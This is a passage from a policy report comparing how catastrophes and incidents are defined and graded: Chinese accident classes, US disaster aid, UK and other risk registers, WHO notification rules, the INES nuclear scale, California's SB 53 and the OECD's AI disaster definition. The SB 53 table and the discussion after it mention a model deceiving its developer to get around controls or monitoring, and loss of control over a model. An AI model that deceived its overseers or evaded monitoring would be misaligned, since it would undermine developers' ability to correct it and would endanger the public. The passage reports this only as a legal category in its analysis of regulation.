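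| Serious | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50 million to under 100 million yuan |
| Relatively serious | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10 million to under 50 million yuan |
| Ordinary | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Under 10 million yuan |

An accident is classed by deaths, serious injuries or economic losses, and meeting the threshold for any one of them is enough. Losses of roughly $14 million put an accident in the top class, so a factory fire that hurts nobody can be in the same class as a mine collapse that kills thirty. Deaths and serious injuries have separate thresholds, whereas California's SB 53 adds them together.

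An accident's class determines which level of government investigates it. County governments investigate ordinary accidents, city governments relatively serious ones, and provincial governments serious ones. The State Council, or a department it authorises, investigates the worst. This system also passes problems to governments with more resources, but it does so based on the size of the accident, regardless of the county's wealth.

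Fixed numbers make the first decision quick, though the count can change. If an injured worker dies within 30 days (seven for fires and road accidents), the toll goes up, and a higher level of government may take over the investigation. Fixed numbers also give a company with nine deaths a reason to hide a tenth, because it would bring in provincial investigators.

China's central authorities issued a national emergency plan in February 2025 that names AI safety among the risks it covers. If an AI system caused an explosion at a chemical plant, officials could use the accident classes to grade it. But those classes apply to accidents during production and business, so it's less clear how officials would grade an incident in which an AI system gave thousands of patients dangerous advice. California's SB 53 also sets its numerical thresholds in advance, although incident reports go to the state's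 emergency agency.

### A political decision, and often a late one

The main objection to the American method is that a politician makes the final decision, sometimes months after the event. The best evidence for this is an Associated Press analysis published in ABC News' *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid, denying Democratic states more* (2026). In Donald Trump's second term, approval has taken an average of a month and a half after the request. It took about three weeks in Trump's first term and under Joe Biden, and less than two weeks under the four presidents before them. Damage assessment comes before the request, so the total wait has often been longer than two months. In July 2026, Trump denied requests from Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Rhode Island over a February snowstorm.

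The analysis also found that Trump approved 80% of requests from Republican governors and about 60% of those from Democratic ones. He approved over three-quarters of requests from states that had voted for him in 2024 and less than half of those from other states. The White House denies that politics plays any part and attributes the delays to a more thorough review.

Approval rates alone don't show that politics decided a particular case, because some states may have sent weaker requests. In Trump's first term, states that had opposed him had slightly higher approval rates than states that had supported him. But the current gap between states that supported the president and states that opposed him is wider than under any earlier president since 1989, and a state whose request is denied has no binding standard to cite in an appeal. Brown (2026), in *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster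 aid is still uncertain*, found that states were still unsure in September what support they could count on.

Presidents have also had room to interpret which kinds of event qualify. The statute's list of natural catastrophes does not mention disease, and a Congressional Research Service report, *Would an Influenza Pandemic Qualify as a Major Disaster Under the Stafford Act?*, addressed the question. In 2020 Trump declared a major disaster over COVID-19 in every state. In 2016 FEMA had refused Michigan's request for a declaration over lead in Flint's water. The two cases differ legally, but a governor could hardly have predicted both results from the statute.

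Defenders of the capacity test reply that a fixed number ignores vulnerability, as EM-DAT does in the case of the village struck by lightning. This is a good argument for considering capacity but a much weaker one for presidential discretion, because Congress could keep the test and require aid whenever a published measure of capacity was met. The per-resident indicator could serve as a crude measure, and it would work better if it reflected what each state can raise, as FEMA proposed.

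FEMA already has a more ambitious measure, the National Risk Index, which scores every American county on 18 natural hazards. It starts with the average loss expected in a year, raises the score where residents are socially vulnerable, and lowers it where the community is better able to recover. FEMA can do this before a flood, so it avoids the delay of judging capacity afterwards. But GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) found that FEMA had not consistently tested how much the results depended on its choice of data and method. GAO recommended such tests for future changes, and the Department of Homeland Security declined, saying it had no data updates planned. That uncertainty is acceptable when a planner is comparing counties, but a county that lost aid because of its score would have good reason to sue.

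All of these measures depend on the victims living in one place, with a government whose budget and hospitals somebody can examine. That works for floods and for the imagined cyberattack, which hit a single region, but it would not work for a fraud by AI systems that took the savings of 100,000 people across forty countries. Each town might have only a few victims and cope easily, even if many of those people could not.

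## National risk registers: a catastrophe is a score on a scale

Governments have to divide limited money among protections such as flood defences, vaccines and backup systems for hospitals before they know what disaster will happen or whom it will hurt. Hydrologists forecast water levels, epidemiologists estimate infections, and intelligence officers judge what an attacker wants and can do, but each field's measures mean little to specialists in the others. Without a common scale, a minister comparing these risks has little to go on except which disaster happened most recently and which department argues best.

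National risk registers score risks on a common scale. The United Kingdom's runs from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood, and "catastrophic" is the top score for impact. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK government (2025) described writing an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk. The plans include rough thresholds at which the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the others, would lead the response.

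### How the UK scores a risk

The register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Each risk is the responsibility of a department or another government body, whose officials first agree on a reasonable worst-case scenario. According to an internal method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Cabinet Office then gave the department a spreadsheet for the scenario's likelihood and impacts.

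The scores depend heavily on which scenario officials choose. The likelihood score is the chance that this scenario happens at least once, which is lower than the chance of a flood or pandemic of any kind. Officials leave out the most extreme scenarios, so events worse than the register's catastrophic risks are possible.

The table combines the likelihood scale with the example impact indicators in the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025).

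| Score | Likelihood | Impact label | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

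The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* used the same figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the same upper limits of 200 deaths and 400 casualties for a "moderate" risk in the 2026 edition.

The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because officials consider every risk in the assessment fairly unlikely. This can make the labels confusing. The 2026 guide calls the 5–25% chance of a pandemic "High", but British intelligence analysts' standard term for the same range is "highly unlikely".

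Scoring attacks over two years and accidents over five can make an attack look less likely than an equally likely accident. An attack with a 12% chance of happening within two years scores 4. If the danger stayed constant, its chance over five years would be about 27%, and an accident with that chance over five years scores 5.

On the impact scale, the upper limit for deaths rises fivefold with each score, while the economic bands rise tenfold. A score of 2 starts at nine deaths or an economic cost of about £10 million, a little over £1 million per death. A score of 5 starts at 1,001 deaths or about £10 billion, roughly £10 million per death. The table therefore gives deaths more weight relative to money as events get larger, though officials do not present it as a way of pricing lives.

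Deaths and economic costs belong to only two of the seven dimensions, human welfare and economic damage. The others are essential services, behaviour (including public outrage), security, the environment and international relations. Officials score each dimension from 0 to 5 and combine the scores, and how they combine them can decide whether a risk counts as catastrophic. Under an older method in the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, overall impact was the mean of five scores. In the 2026 guide, the UK government describes overall impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions.

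Suppose officials gave the imagined cyberattack on power and water companies 2 for human welfare, 4 for economic damage, 5 for essential services and 1 for each of the other dimensions. The mean would be about 2.1, which is "limited", but the attack would be "catastrophic" if the worst dimension decided the result. Averaging makes it hard for a disaster to reach the top score unless it does many kinds of damage, so the newer approach seems better suited to finding catastrophes.

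Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local areas then challenge the scores. The government wants the panels to prevent groupthink, which is a danger when the department responsible for a risk also assesses it. By July 2025 five expert groups were reviewing updates to the assessment, and officials expected to have three more ready by early 2026.

### How a pandemic scores 5

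In the 2025 register, only five entries had an impact score of 5: a nuclear accident in Britain; a radiation release from a site overseas; the largest chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; a failure of the national electricity network; and a pandemic. The pandemic was rated the most likely of the five.

The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* describes a scenario in which a respiratory disease spreads unchecked. Half the population, about 33.5 million people, falls ill. Of these, 4% (1.34 million) need hospital care and 2.5% (about 840,000) die. The emergency stage lasts at least nine months.

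That death toll is about 840 times the threshold for a score of 5. The economic cost is also far above the top band's threshold. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) adapts the same scenario for influenza and estimates a cost of £1.9 trillion. But an event that killed 1,001 people would also score 5 for deaths. Although the scale can separate a catastrophe from a serious accident, it gives the same score to a catastrophe several hundred times worse.

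The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* gives some evidence of how officials estimated likelihood before Covid-19. It quotes a briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018. The briefing put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. Over five years that comes to about 14%, within the register's present band of 5–25%.

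However, the briefing paired this figure with a worst case of 750,000 deaths, and none of the three pandemics killed nearly that many people in Britain. The 3% was the chance of any influenza pandemic, so the chance of one as bad as the worst case was presumably lower. Under the register's current method, officials must estimate the likelihood of the scenario itself, which should avoid this mismatch, but they have very few past pandemics to base an estimate on.

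British agencies also disagree about where the top of the scale begins. UKHSA calls a death toll "catastrophic" only above 5,000, so an outbreak that killed 2,000 people would score 5 for deaths in the register and 4 in the agency's assessment. UKHSA says some of its thresholds differ because it focuses on health.

The likelihoods seem to differ too. Le Net (2026) reported in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* that the agency puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25% over five years. The agency's coronavirus scenario has 100,000 deaths in the first year, so it could reasonably be more likely than the register's pandemic. That explanation doesn't work for influenza, because the agency adapted its influenza scenario from the register.

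### The Covid-19 Inquiry's criticism

From 2005 until Covid-19, British risk assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk. Officials were right to expect a pandemic, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that they had relied too heavily on a single pandemic scenario.

NHS Providers (2024) summarise five criticisms. One is the reliance on influenza. Planners also concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease instead of stopping its spread. They did not adequately consider how one emergency sets off others, and they failed to appreciate long-term risks and their effects on vulnerable people. The risk assessment was also too weakly connected to the plans for dealing with the risk.

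The second criticism is closely related to the worst-case method. A scenario in which nothing slows the disease helps a planner work out how many hospital beds and mortuary places the country might need. It is much less useful for deciding whether to close borders or how quickly to build up testing. The current pandemic scenario still assumes an unmitigated disease, although the Cabinet Office now lists contact tracing, testing and border measures among the responses to prepare.

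A single national scenario can also hide differences between places. Scotland published its own risk assessment in 2018, but the inquiry found that officials had essentially replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones and had not adequately analysed what might make Scotland's population more or less vulnerable.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended an approach that "moves away from a reliance on single reasonable worst-case scenarios" and assesses a wider range of scenarios. Its second report repeated this in November 2025. In an extract in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the inquiry argues that decision-makers can react faster if they have considered more scenarios in advance, although no plan can cover everything.

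The government had a reasonable defence of its earlier approach. A plan for influenza should overlap considerably with plans for other diseases that spread through the air, and the register is meant to prepare the country for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. Officials also already divide some risks into separate scenarios, such as coastal, river and surface-water flooding. But planning around shared consequences is less useful for prevention, because measures that stop one disease may do little against another.

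Officials have since replaced the single disease in the pandemic entry with a more generic scenario, according to an internal assessment published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The public entry now lists variations, including a new coronavirus and a sexually transmitted infection, and the government plans for five routes of transmission.

The government also promised to review its method from late 2025 and consider how to make alternative scenarios more prominent. With the Royal Academy of Engineering, it began work on a pilot to assess the country's ability to respond to a broader range of scenarios. But the guide to the 2026 register still describes the reasonable worst-case scenario as the basis for planning, so the government has only partly answered the inquiry. A grid needs one position for each risk, and a wide range of scenarios would spread across several squares. Following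 the recommendation fully may therefore make risks somewhat harder to compare.

### Acute and chronic risks

The register covers only acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as floods and terrorist attacks. The UK government uses the term chronic risks for continuous challenges that do damage over years, such as climate change. The register last included chronic risks in 2020. In July 2025 the government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a separate assessment of 26 of them.

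Officials did not score these risks, because they consider probability-based methods less effective for systemic, long-lasting harms. Climate change, for example, is already happening, so it makes little sense to ask how likely it is to happen within five years. Instead, officials reviewed the evidence on each risk, held workshops on how it might develop, and mapped which other risks it could make worse.

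As a result, some very large harms have no impact score. The 2023 register attributes an estimated 7,600 deaths a year in the UK to antimicrobial resistance, which occurs when microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them. That death toll would be more than seven times the register's top threshold if it came from a single event. Serious and organised crime costs the country at least £37 billion a year, which would also score 5 if it were the cost of one event.

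The government keeps these harms separate because they need different responses, not because it considers them less important. A flood requires rescue teams and shelters, while drug resistance requires years of changes in how doctors and farmers use antibiotics. The register therefore omits some of the worst harms facing Britain.

### Where AI fits in the British system

Officials list AI as a chronic risk, under technology and cyber security. Their assessment focuses on the most capable general-purpose systems. They describe these systems as a source of large economic benefits but also of lasting problems, because AI may advance faster than safety measures and people may misuse it.

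The harms in the assessment include unfair decisions by AI systems that learned from biased data, and criminals' use of AI for fraud or to produce images of child sexual abuse. Automation could also reduce employment and, with it, tax revenue. Officials expect that easier access to AI, particularly through open-source models, could help less skilled attackers in the short term. In the longer term, they are unsure how many jobs AI will displace and warn that an arms race between countries could make agreement on misuse harder to reach.

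The assessment contains no estimate of deaths, economic losses or likelihood for AI. The section "Whether the likelihood of an AI catastrophe can be stated" covers whether anyone could estimate that likelihood.

AI still affects the acute register indirectly. Whenever officials update an acute risk, they must give evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, interact with it and make it worse. According to the 2026 guide, AI can automate the launch of cyberattacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. The chronic assessment also links AI to biological attacks, because someone might use an advanced system to design a weapon. If that happened, the deaths would count under the existing risk of a biological attack, and AI would be one reason the attack was more likely or more severe.

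This arrangement avoids counting the same deaths twice and makes officials who already understand the hazard responsible for preparing for it. It works less well if an AI system is the main cause of a disaster that no existing entry describes. Some failures might fit "digital resilience failure", a risk that officials added in 2026, drawing on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024. The government already knew of the difficulty in 2023, when that year's register acknowledged that AI has both chronic and acute implications.

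The two lists also change at different speeds. Officials now revise acute risks whenever the evidence changes. They describe the chronic analysis as a snapshot and plan to publish a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029. That interval is sensible for demographic change but long for AI. Other parts of government move faster. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, replaces planning scenarios for policymakers that were first developed in 2023.

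### The Dutch and Swiss methods

Dutch analysts also plot likelihood against impact, with five grades from A to E. The government's 2009 guidance reserves the top grade, "catastrophic", for more than 10,000 deaths or more than €50 billion in losses. A disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the highest score for deaths in Britain but only the second-highest in the Netherlands, which has about a quarter of Britain's population.

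The Swiss civil protection office converts damage into money, so it has no top category. Its 2020 analysis described each of 44 hazards at three levels of intensity and compared them at the middle level, "major". It used twelve indicators to measure harm to people, the environment, the economy and society, then converted the results into Swiss francs and added them up. For deliberate attacks, it judged how plausible each scenario was instead of estimating its frequency.

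A total in francs has no upper limit, so a pandemic that killed hundreds of thousands would have a far higher total than an accident that killed a thousand. But Swiss officials have to put an explicit price on a death, which the British scale only implies.

### Global catastrophe in American law

These national methods mainly measure harm to one country. In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence legislation, and asked for an assessment of threats to civilisation as a whole.

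The act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale. It defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Its definition of a "catastrophic incident" is close to the one Congress adopted after Hurricane Katrina.

None of these definitions includes a number of deaths or a sum of money. The American government used numerical thresholds in an earlier exercise, the Strategic National Risk Assessment (see "How large a loss must be"). Thresholds matter less at this scale, because human extinction would be recognisable without one, but it is harder to say when civilisation has been "set back". Covid-19 killed millions of people and disrupted almost every country, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it qualified.

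The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate the assessment. They must obtain expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. Britain uses a five-year horizon for accidents and natural events. The longer American horizon suits dangers that are very unlikely in any five-year period but would affect everyone.

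RAND, an American research organisation, published an assessment for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. It covered six threats: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, and AI. The researchers concluded that global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the following decade. They attributed this to the last four threats, all of which depend heavily on human activity.

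Like British officials, RAND's researchers treated AI as something that could make other disasters, including pandemics and nuclear war, more likely or more severe. They also considered whether AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and whether humans might lose control over their own future. The British assessment of AI does not discuss that last possibility.

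## Public health and nuclear safety: act on the warning sign

A risk register helps officials prepare for a disaster, but it doesn't oblige anyone to report the first signs of one. Most definitions that insurers and disaster agencies use apply only after losses have occurred or a hospital has run out of beds. Public health and nuclear officials have also written rules for events that have hurt hardly anyone yet, such as a single infection or a backup pump that would not have started if needed.

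The argument for acting so early depends on how fast a harm can grow. Suppose infections with a new virus double every week, and the virus kills 1% of the people who catch it, three weeks after infection. Fifty deaths would mean that total infections had reached 5,000 three weeks earlier and had since doubled three times, to 40,000. Officials who waited for the fiftieth death would begin their response with 40,000 infections, when acting on the first case might have meant isolating only one patient and a few dozen contacts. Waiting does much less harm after an earthquake, because most of the damage happens before anyone could act. A warning-sign trigger, which is a duty to report or act before anybody has confirmed harm, is therefore most useful when a harm spreads and somebody could still stop it.

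### One case of smallpox

Under the International Health Regulations, countries must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks. The regulations once covered only three diseases, according to *Global Public Health Security*. Countries rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, to cover any event that might become an international health emergency.

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) lists four diseases for which a government must notify WHO of even a single case: smallpox, polio caused by wild-type viruses, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. If a farm worker catches a new subtype of influenza and recovers within a week, the government must still notify WHO.

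For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the event doing serious damage to public health, or could it?
- Is there something unusual or unexpected about it?
- Is there a real chance that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a real chance that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If any two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO. Officials must always answer the questions for certain diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola. Amendments adopted in 2024 added clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which would have included the first known cases of Covid-19.

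The impact can count as serious "even if no or very few human cases have yet been identified". It can also count as serious if the country needs outside help to investigate or control the event, a criterion similar to the disaster agencies' test of capacity to cope. If five airline passengers developed pneumonia from an unknown cause, officials could answer yes to the questions about unusual events and international spread. They would then have to notify WHO even if all five recovered.

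National officials should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, and they must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. They then keep sending case numbers, laboratory results and details of what they have done. WHO can also act on reports from other sources. It asks the government to verify them and expects a first reply within 24 hours. If the government declines WHO's offer to work together and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries.

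WHO's Director-General decides whether the event is an international emergency, after consulting the country and a committee of experts. A declaration leads to temporary recommendations on matters such as travellers and cargo. These do not bind governments, and they expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Since September 2025, the regulations in most countries have also included a higher category, the "pandemic emergency". This category can apply before health systems in several countries are overwhelmed, because a high risk of that is enough to meet its condition on health-system capacity.

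The warning sign therefore triggers only a notification to WHO, which normally doesn't share it with other countries until it has a stated reason to. This makes an early trigger tolerable, because a mistaken notification wastes some of officials' time, whereas an automatic travel ban could ruin a country's tourist season over one patient.

### Failed safeguards at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers rely on several layers of protection, so that if one fails another can still prevent an accident. Because of this approach, called defence in depth, a plant can come close to disaster without releasing any radiation.

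Officials can grade such events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed in 1990. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The table draws on the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009).

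| Level | Name | What it covers, or an example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | Weakened safeguards only |
| 2 | Incident | More seriously weakened safeguards, or limited actual consequences |
| 3 | Serious incident | As for level 2, but worse; the highest level for an event without actual consequences |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One death from radiation |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
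| 6 | Serious accident | A larger release than at level 5 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |

Most events that officials rate are failures of equipment or procedure that harm nobody. According to the manual, if officials rated these by consequences alone, they would all score zero and the scale would have no real value. Officials instead consider how much protection remained and how bad the accident could have been without it. Suppose inspectors find that two of a reactor's three backup generators would not have started in a power cut. Nobody needed them, but the operators had been relying on one generator without knowing it. Officials can also raise a rating by one level if the failure reveals a poor safety culture or a common cause that could disable several safeguards at once.

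Officials rate accidents with large releases by the amount of radioactive material that escaped instead of the doses people received. A quick evacuation can keep doses low even when a reactor has failed badly, and a rating based on doses would then make the accident look minor. Any definition of catastrophe that counts only casualties has the same problem, because a good emergency response can keep a very dangerous event below the threshold.

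IAEA's *The INES Scale* describes INES as a voluntary way to communicate with the public and warns against using it to decide on an emergency response, so a rating is not meant to trigger action. The IAEA encourages countries to share events at level 2 or above, within 24 hours if possible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event scale* says the agency does not require plants to use INES, but has committed to sending ratings for events at those levels to the IAEA. AI legislators could learn from INES how to grade a near miss, but they would have to write the reporting duty themselves.

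International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle, so that investigators look for causes instead of someone to punish. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which cites this requirement, found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses in general, though California's SB 53 does so for one kind of event.

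### California's critical safety incidents

SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, lists four kinds. One concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. The list was broader earlier in 2025, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recorded that July.

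| Incident | July 2025 bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, changes or steals model weights without authorization | No harm needed | Must result in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm needed | Harm needed |
| The developer loses control of a model | Must cause death, bodily injury or financial damage | Must cause death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | No harm needed | No harm needed, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

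Two entries, on model weights and loss of control, now require a death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough, which is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The entry on catastrophic risks requires harm but does not limit it to death or injury, so it could cover property damage. Only the entry on deception can apply before harm occurs. The triggers in the EU's AI Act also generally require harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights, according to Gomez and colleagues.

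The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns. One change limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Yet the analysis describes the purpose of reporting as dealing with potential harms before they become catastrophes. Its example of an incident that a developer would have to report to law enforcement is the discovery that a model helped develop a bioweapon. Under the bill's definition, that discovery would apparently not count as an incident until the weapon harmed somebody, unless the model had also deceived its developer.

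SB 53's faster deadline doesn't solve this, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Developers normally have 15 days to report these incidents, and 24 hours if one poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If thieves copied a model's weights and the developer feared an attack the next day, the law would let the developer decide whether to warn the authorities.

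Tsalidis, a critic of the change, told the San Francisco Public Press that stolen model weights should be a "huge, huge red flag" (*California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*). At the time, New York's RAISE bill covered theft and other listed events if they provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm.

Legislators had a reasonable case for narrowing the July version, which could have covered an employee who opened a file without permission and did nothing with it. But they could have narrowed it without requiring an injury. In the entry on deception, they added a requirement of a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the same wording would have worked for stolen weights.

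### When to report before harm

Gomez and colleagues, who tested a set of reporting criteria on ten AI incidents, propose three conditions that together justify reporting before harm:

- there is little time to intervene;
- without action, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable;
- no single actor can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself.

Suppose a developer discovers that three days ago somebody copied the weights of a model that can give expert help with biological weapons. There is little time to intervene, because the thief can make more copies within hours and the developer cannot recall them. Police might still find the server holding the stolen weights if they hear about the theft that day, but probably not after the copies have spread.

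The condition about visibility also holds. The developer knows about the theft but cannot see what the thief does with the model on another computer. If an attack followed months later, doctors would see the patients without knowing that an AI model was involved. Under SB 53 the developer would have to report the theft once it had resulted in injury, but may be unable to establish that it had. Gomez and colleagues add that developers, who usually see the hazard first, have the least institutional incentive to report it.

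It is less clear that severe harm is highly probable, because that depends largely on who took the weights. A competitor might only want to copy the product, and a criminal might sell cheap access to people who use the model for homework. Even a thief who wanted to build a weapon would need materials and laboratory skill. If "high probability" means more likely than not, many thefts of very dangerous models would not meet the test.

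The International Health Regulations, which Gomez and colleagues cite as the clearest precedent, are less demanding. A country must report a single case of a new influenza subtype because it may have a serious impact, even though most such cases probably won't start a pandemic. Weighing probability against severity would make more sense, so that a small chance of mass death could justify a report. The duty to report could then cover the theft of any model that its developer has assessed as capable of contributing to a catastrophe. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to set and assess thresholds for such capabilities, so this would not need a new classification system.

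### False alarms and heavy reporting

Early triggers inevitably catch some events that would have come to nothing. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, measured how often this would happen with WHO's four-question test. An investigator applied the test to 175 past events, using only the information available at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The test flagged 44 of the 46 events that had been, but also 80 of the 129 that had not, so nearly two in three notifications would have been false alarms.

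Edelstein and colleagues consider this acceptable, because missing a real emergency would be much worse and countries send few notifications. On their figures, the rule is worthwhile if the benefit of catching one emergency early outweighs the burden of about two unnecessary reports, which it easily does when the emergency could be a pandemic. The error rate in practice may also be lower, because the investigator applied the criteria strictly, while officials would use their judgement to screen out the least worrying events.

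The number of reports has indeed been small. By December 2011, about four years after the regulations took effect, WHO's secure website listed 24 events reported by the United States, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. But Edelstein and colleagues cite a finding of little evidence that countries routinely used the four questions, so the number may be low partly because officials seldom applied the rule.

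False alarms could be a much bigger problem for AI. About a quarter of the events in the study were real emergencies. If only 1% of the events that AI developers checked were dangerous, a rule with the same accuracy would flag about 620 of every 1,000, and only about 10 of those would be dangerous. A small government office could easily overlook those 10 among the rest.

More specific criteria would help. The investigator's answers matched the experts' judgments in hindsight 96% of the time on travel and trade restrictions, but only 50% of the time on whether the impact was serious. Edelstein and colleagues suggest defining more precisely what makes an event serious or unusual. For AI, "somebody has copied the weights of a model above a stated capability level" would be easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk", the phrase in SB 53's entry on deception. A short list of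 such events would work like WHO's list of four diseases, with broader questions for cases nobody foresaw.

Industry groups opposed SB 53's reporting rules on other grounds. They told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive. The complaint about time is fairly weak, because the report needs only a date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can also amend the report later, much as nuclear officials issue provisional ratings and correct them when they know more.

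The complaint about fines deserves more weight, because a company that fears a penalty for staying silent may report every doubtful event. Fear can also discourage reporting. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* found that 5% of the officials responsible for contact with WHO said they had at some point decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency. One gave "maybe fear of its impact" as the reason. The true share could be higher, since people may not want to admit this.

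Confidentiality can reduce that fear. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and starting in 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year. But if a developer reports a warning sign and the office does nothing, the public may not find out until somebody is hurt.

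## What AI laws took from these definitions

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Swiss Re includes an event in its *sigma* figures at 50 injured, and China moves an industrial accident into its second-highest class at 50 serious injuries. The shared number is weak evidence that California copied either definition, because fifty is a round number that drafters could have chosen without knowing of them. Swiss Re and China's State Council also count the injured separately from the dead, while SB 53 adds them together.

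Evidence of borrowing comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

- an express credit, where the drafters name their source or cite another law's definition;
- shared wording, where a phrase is too long or too unusual for two people to have written it independently;
- shared structure, where the same parts fit together in the same way;
- mere resemblance, where two definitions agree on something that many people could have thought of.

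A shared structure is weak evidence of borrowing on its own, because people who face the same problem often reach the same solution. The figure of fifty is only a resemblance.

The origins of AI law's definitions of catastrophe are much less certain than those of its definitions of artificial intelligence. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) traces almost every legal definition of artificial intelligence to one of four families. When legislators adopt the family that began in US defence law, they usually cite it directly.

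### The OECD's "AI disaster"

The definition that borrows most clearly from disaster agencies has no legal force. It comes from *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which proposed a vocabulary for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The paper defines an AI disaster as a serious AI incident that disrupts how a community or society functions and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources". The effects can be immediate and local, or widespread and long-lasting.

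Perset and Aranda say they based this on the definitions of disaster used by UNDRR and the Red Cross federation, the IFRC. The reference to a community's "own resources" comes from the IFRC's definition, and "may test or exceed" comes from UNDRR's notes.

The OECD puts that phrase in the definition itself but keeps the "may", so its definition is less strict than the IFRC's. An event could qualify if it strains a community's capacity, or perhaps even if it only might do so.

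To count as an AI disaster, an event must also be a serious AI incident. That means an AI system's development, use or malfunction has led, directly or indirectly, to at least one of several harms. These include a single death, serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment.

If an AI system had helped carry out the imagined attack on power and water companies, the forty deaths would make it a serious AI incident, and the overwhelmed hospitals would probably make it a disaster. The imagined fraud across forty countries could easily be a serious incident but not a disaster, because its victims are so spread out.

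No legislature appears to have adopted the definition. Perset and Aranda label it a draft and leave how to judge seriousness for later. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* calls it a proposed definition. The OECD did not expect every government to copy the text, because it wanted countries to be able to compare incidents while each decided which ones to cover.

The term "disaster" has survived in a reporting form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items that a report on an AI incident could contain, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory item is severity, with the options hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* describes the framework as non-binding.

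Whoever fills in the form has to decide whether a community could cope, which American officials decide only after inspecting the damage. Entering the number of deaths or the size of the losses is optional, so two people could easily grade the same event differently.

The options also mix potential harm with actual harm. The form lists a "serious hazard" below an "incident", even though the hazard might be a fault that could have killed thousands and the incident might be a minor injury. Nuclear officials partly avoid this problem on the INES scale by grading near misses by how much protection remained.

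### From SB 1047 to SB 53

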